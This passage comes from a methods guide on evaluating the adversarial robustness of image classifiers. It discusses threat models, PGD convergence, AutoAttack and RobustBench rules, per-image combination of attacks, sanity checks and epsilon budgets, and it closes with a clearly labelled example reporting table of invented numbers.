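A robustness claim is testable only if it comes with a threat model, which for Carlini and colleagues covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. In a typical CIFAR-10 test, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong label. The threat model also determines which attacks can refute the claim. A successful l-infinity attack is useful to know about, but it doesn't disprove a claim of robustness only in the l2 norm.

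The attacker should also know how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each image, if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. For a pruned or quantized network, the threat model should specify whether the attacker has the compressed network itself or only the original.

Clean accuracy should be reported with every robust accuracy, because a defence that causes many errors on ordinary images may not be worth using where attacks are rare. An ordinary network without adversarial training is a useful reference. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds such references because the RobustBench leaderboard concentrates on robust models. In the leaderboard's 2021 results for CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 94.8% clean accuracy. The most robust model, which used extra training data, had 92.2%, and the most robust model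 without extra data had 88.5%. Croce and colleagues mark the models trained on extra data because it improves both clean and robust accuracy.

### A PGD run that has converged

PGD takes little compute, is familiar, and gives results that are easy to check. A paper should give its epsilon, step size, number of steps, loss function, starting point and number of restarts. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing whether the number of steps is large enough by doubling it and seeing whether the attack succeeds on more images. At 8/255 they expect the attack to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, which apparently means one pixel level, although they mention cases that needed a million. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a paper can't justify a low step count as part of its threat model.

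Every model in a comparison should pass the doubling test, because a ranking goes wrong when the attack has converged on some models and not on others. Adding BIM as a second attack contributes little, since it differs from PGD only in its starting point.

Pintor and colleagues describe six ways in which a gradient attack can fail, with a sign that software can detect for each:

| Problem | Sign | Usual remedy |
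|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the calculation fails | Approximate the derivative of the faulty operation |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more between almost identical images | Average over random draws or small shifts of the image |
| Wrong image returned | The attack found an adversarial example but ended on a harmless image | Keep the best image found |
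| Unfinished search | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Attack on a stand-in | The image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Search stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on epsilon | Change the loss |

They recommend checking a small sample for the first two problems before starting, since either would waste the full run. The next three can be checked after the run. If the attack still fails for no apparent reason, the last test is to remove the limit on epsilon.

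Returning the wrong image is a programming error that affected PGD in the four most-used attack libraries at the time. On the k-winners-take-all defence, the original attack had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images. Keeping those examples would have lowered accuracy from 67% to about 44%, and fixing the other problems as well lowered it to 9%. For an ensemble that is evidently the ADP defence described earlier, the attack stopped searching too soon. Accuracy was 48% with 10 steps and 0% with 100. Each figure comes from only 100 images, but drops this large can't be sampling error.

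### AutoAttack and RobustBench's rules

AutoAttack is still the usual next step. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the default benchmark for defences, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. Its fixed settings make results from different papers comparable.

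RobustBench accepts only models on which Croce and colleagues expect AutoAttack to work well. A model must have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and make predictions without running an optimization loop. The first rule excludes defences that quantize their inputs. Networks with rounded activations can also have zero gradients, so their AutoAttack scores should be reported with a warning and the result of a second attack.

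AutoAttack gives a warning when Square Attack, its black-box part, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based parts. Croce and colleagues added the warning because AutoAttack overstated the robustness of the k-winners-take-all model.

The leaderboard also has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has achieved, and papers could usefully include one too. The AutoAttack column compares models under equal conditions, while the lowest-accuracy column is closer to each model's true robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that if a later attack reduced an older defence's claimed accuracy from 99% to 80%, new papers should compare themselves with 80%.

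Defences that break RobustBench's rules need more care. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) removes possible perturbations from an image before classifying it. It cites evidence that AutoAttack overstates the robustness of defences based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, and that PGD with gradients averaged over random draws works better. Yet it uses AutoAttack, for fairness, when comparing its defence with adversarially trained models. Using the same attack on both kinds of defence doesn't make the comparison fair if that attack is known to be weaker against one of them.

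### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adapted attack is necessary if a defence includes rounding, randomness, image processing or a detector, or if an earlier test produced a warning. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to identify what might make an ordinary attack fail on the defence, and then remove that obstacle. It helps to do this in stages. For a random defence, they suggest first fixing the random draw. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to randomness. A new attack should also be able to break a model already known to be weak.

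The loss may also need to be adapted to the defence. The DLR loss in AutoAttack fixes the problem of oversized logits, but Pintor and colleagues found two defences with detectors on which it did much worse than cross-entropy. Auto-PGD left the first defence with 68% accuracy using DLR and 3% using cross-entropy, and the second with 20% and 2%. The second model often gave all classes nearly the same score, which made the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small.

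*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) gives a recent example of an adapted attack. The defence replaces a robust network's last layer with one that measures the distance from an image's features to a typical point for each class. These points depend partly on the old layer's predicted labels, so a tiny change to an image can make them jump, and the gradient does not reflect these jumps. Wang therefore attacks two smoother substitutes, one with the old last layer and one with probabilities instead of hard labels, and tests the resulting images on the real model. Wang then runs Square Attack directly on the real model.

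Attacking a substitute is much better than running PGD on the defence unchanged, but it usually leaves a larger attack gap than a direct attack. The original networks can be attacked directly, so some of the reported gains, which range from 0.4 to 5.6 points, could come from a weaker attack on the new models. The typical points also depend on the other images in the same batch, so the results should include the batch size and how the images are grouped.

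### Combining attacks image by image

If a researcher runs several attacks at the same epsilon, an image should count as robust only if all of them fail:

$$R_{\text{all}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{A}\; \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

The minimum is 1 if the model is right under every attack $A$, and 0 if any attack succeeds. Here is an invented example with five images and two attacks:

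| Image | First attack | Second attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Robust |
| 2 | Correct | Wrong | Broken |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Broken |
| 4 | Wrong | Correct | Broken |
| 5 | Wrong | Correct | Broken |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The average and the minimum of the two accuracies are both 60%. But together the attacks found adversarial examples for four of the five images, so true robust accuracy is at most 20%.

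The wrong summary can also reverse a ranking. Suppose both attacks break the same three images on a second model, so that it scores 40% however the results are combined. It trails the first model by 20 points in average and lowest accuracy across the attacks, but leads by 20 points when an image counts as correct only if neither attack breaks it.

Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest single attack often gives a result very close to the combined one, but combining the attacks properly is still better because it requires no further attacks. Averaging accuracy across attacks is worse, since adding a weak attack raises the score. Croce and colleagues mention this as one of the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark. Wang defines worst-case robustness as the minimum accuracy across the attacks. Read literally, that is the 60% in the example, not the 20%.

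Randomised defences are an exception, because repeated tests alone will eventually produce an error. A model that classifies an image correctly 95% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one mistake in 20 tries, even if nobody changes the image. For these models, the researcher should choose the final perturbed image first and then measure average accuracy on fresh random draws.

### Sanity checks

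Some results are impossible for true robust accuracy, or for an attack that is working properly. These checks, most of them from Carlini and colleagues, cost little:

| What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Accuracy doesn't rise as epsilon grows | The attack steps over adversarial examples, or the network has learned to recognise its images |
| Accuracy doesn't rise when the attack takes more steps | The attack returns its last image instead of its best one, or its steps are too large |
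| PGD breaks at least as many images as FGSM | The step size is wrong, or the gradients mislead PGD |
| Gradient attacks do better than black-box attacks and random noise | The model masks its gradients |
| Accuracy reaches zero with no limit on epsilon | The gradient has vanished, the search is stuck, or the code has a bug |
| Accuracy under attack isn't above clean accuracy | The perturbations reveal the correct label, or the scoring is wrong |

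A difference of a few images in 10,000 may be due to random starting points, so only a clear violation matters. The checks should come before the attacks are combined. Counting every image broken at 2/255 as broken at 4/255 and 8/255 is correct and gives a better final figure, but it guarantees that accuracy never rises with epsilon, so even a faulty attack would pass the first check.

With no limit on epsilon, an attacker can replace any image with one from another class, so the attack should always succeed unless the model gives every image the same label. Pintor and colleagues ran this check on six published robust models, using ten images for each, and found that Auto-PGD failed on at least two images for every model. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, which may be too strong a claim about the scores at 8/255. In later l-infinity tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack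 scored at least 98% on all 30 models for optimality, the AttackBench measure described earlier. It therefore came close to the best result from their whole pool of attacks, although those attacks all use gradients and could share a weakness. If an attack fails with no limit on epsilon, that is still a good reason to try another loss.

### A standard budget or a full curve?

Croce and colleagues rank models at one fixed budget for each dataset and norm. The main argument for a fixed budget is that it stops researchers from choosing an epsilon that favours their own method. For example, SIP-AT leads standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100 at 2/255 but trails it at 8/255, so researchers free to choose one budget could report either method as more robust. A fixed budget also allows papers to be compared without repeating their experiments, and it can match the training budget. Croce and colleagues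 object to benchmarks that test models under threat models other than those used in training, or with excessively large perturbations.

Scionis and colleagues argue that any single epsilon is arbitrary and that a model's robustness should be described by a curve across budgets. A curve shows where two models swap ranks, and it still separates models that all score zero at the standard budget. Reporting the curve also makes it harder to benefit from tuning a method to 8/255, as may have happened with FlyingBird among the pruned networks. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended these curves in 2019, largely because they make several of the sanity checks easy to see.

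A curve of robust accuracy against epsilon doesn't rank models by itself, and authors can still draw attention to the part where their method wins. Scionis and colleagues therefore rank models by the area under the curve, as a share of the area for a hypothetical best model. This removes the choice of epsilon but gives every budget equal weight, including large ones that may not matter. Suppose one model has 60% accuracy up to 8/255 and another has 40% up to 16/255, and each drops to zero beyond that. In units of 1/255, the areas are 4.8 and 6.4. The second model ranks higher, although it is 20 points behind at every budget below 8/255.

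A paper should report its main result at the standard budget, since researchers can't choose that budget after seeing the scores. The same table should include a few other budgets, and a graph can show the full curve of accuracy against budget. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 are sensible choices. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework that checks for masked gradients before attacking, uses 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 instead. Only 0.01 is well below 8/255 (about 0.031), so this set could easily miss a ranking reversal between 2/255 and 4/255. Models without adversarial training need even smaller budgets, like those that Torp and colleagues used.

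### Variation between images and seeds

Papers should report robust accuracy with the number of test images and a standard error or confidence interval. Ideally, they should also publish the result for each image under each attack, so that readers can run a paired test between two models and add a new attack to the combined score without rerunning the old ones.

A paper that compares training methods should also report the number of training seeds and the standard deviation across them. AutoAttack's own randomness matters much less. When Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation was at most 0.018 points. Extra compute is therefore better used for more training runs than for repeating AutoAttack on the same network.

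Publishing the trained networks makes later checks much easier. In their study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues.

### What a cheaper evaluation does to close rankings

Evaluating several training seeds at several budgets takes a lot of compute. In tests by Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one GPU for a CIFAR-10 network with 62.8% robust accuracy at 8/255. At that rate, five seeds at four budgets would take about 236 hours. The total would probably be higher, because more images withstand the early attacks at smaller budgets, and AutoAttack runs its later attacks on those images.

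To save time, Wang used 40 attack steps instead of 100, left out FAB, and tested on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images (2,500). The scores were about 0.5 points higher than on RobustBench. Wang argues that this doesn't affect comparisons because every model had the same settings. That holds only if the shorter attack overstates every model's accuracy by about the same amount. If it adds 0.2 points to one model and 0.8 to another, it reverses any lead of less than 0.6 points that the first model has over the second.

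Using fewer images makes close rankings less reliable. Cutting the test set from 10,000 images to 2,500 doubles the standard error, to 1.0 points at 50% accuracy. Suppose two models disagree on 800 of the 10,000 images, and one leads by 30 images, or 0.3 points. In a random quarter of the test set, the leader's expected lead is 7.5 images with a standard deviation of about 12, so the order would reverse about 25% of the time. If the lead on the full test set were one point, the order would reverse about 2% of the time.

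Leaderboards contain many such close pairs. In 2021, three neighbours on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list had robust accuracies of 59.66%, 59.64% and 59.53%. On 2,500 images, the first and last would be about three images apart. Wang's smallest reported gain, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, equals 10 images. That gain would be statistically significant in a paired test only if the old and new models' results differed on no more than about 20 images. The 5.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 equals 140 images, so attack strength is a bigger concern there than sample size.

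Running a reduced attack on all the images can work quite well. For one analysis, Croce and colleagues used only Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, three target classes and 20 steps per class. On the whole test set, the results differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average. Scionis and colleagues offer sets of attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image, and a user can start with the smallest and extend the same run later. They measured how close each set came to the best curve that all their attacks together could produce. By this measure, under l-infinity, the smallest set did at least as well as AutoAttack on nine of 13 models not used to design it, and the largest did on ten. Each run also gives the whole curve.

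A reasonable compromise is to test every model with a short attack on all the images, then run the full set of attacks on models whose scores are too close to rank confidently. A model with a warning sign also needs the full set, even if its lead is large.

### A model reporting table

The example below uses invented numbers to compare an adversarially trained network with a 4-bit version of it. The test set is all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the attacker knows the whole network, including how it rounds. PGD uses cross-entropy, steps of 2/255 and five random starts, and keeps the best image found. The adapted attack is PGD-100 with a straight-through gradient and rescaled logits. Accuracies are means ± standard deviations over five training seeds.

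| | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Training attack | PGD-10 at 8/255 | PGD-10 at 8/255, with simulated rounding |
| Clean accuracy | 82.4% ± 0.2 | 81.0% ± 0.3 |
| PGD-100 at 8/255 | 52.6% ± 0.2 | 55.9% ± 0.6 |
| PGD-200 at 8/255 | 52.5% ± 0.2 | 55.8% ± 0.6 |
| AutoAttack at 8/255 | 48.9% ± 0.2 | 50.3% ± 0.5 |
| Adapted attack at 8/255 | 51.4% ± 0.2 | 46.9% ± 0.4 |
| **Survives every attack at 8/255** | **48.8% ± 0.2** | **46.1% ± 0.4** |
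| Survives every attack at 4/255 | 67.0% ± 0.2 | 64.4% ± 0.3 |
| Survives every attack at 2/255 | 75.1% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.3 |
| Images only this network gets right under every attack at 8/255 (first seed) | 640 | 370 |
| Failed sanity checks | None | Square Attack breaks images that AutoAttack's gradient attacks miss |
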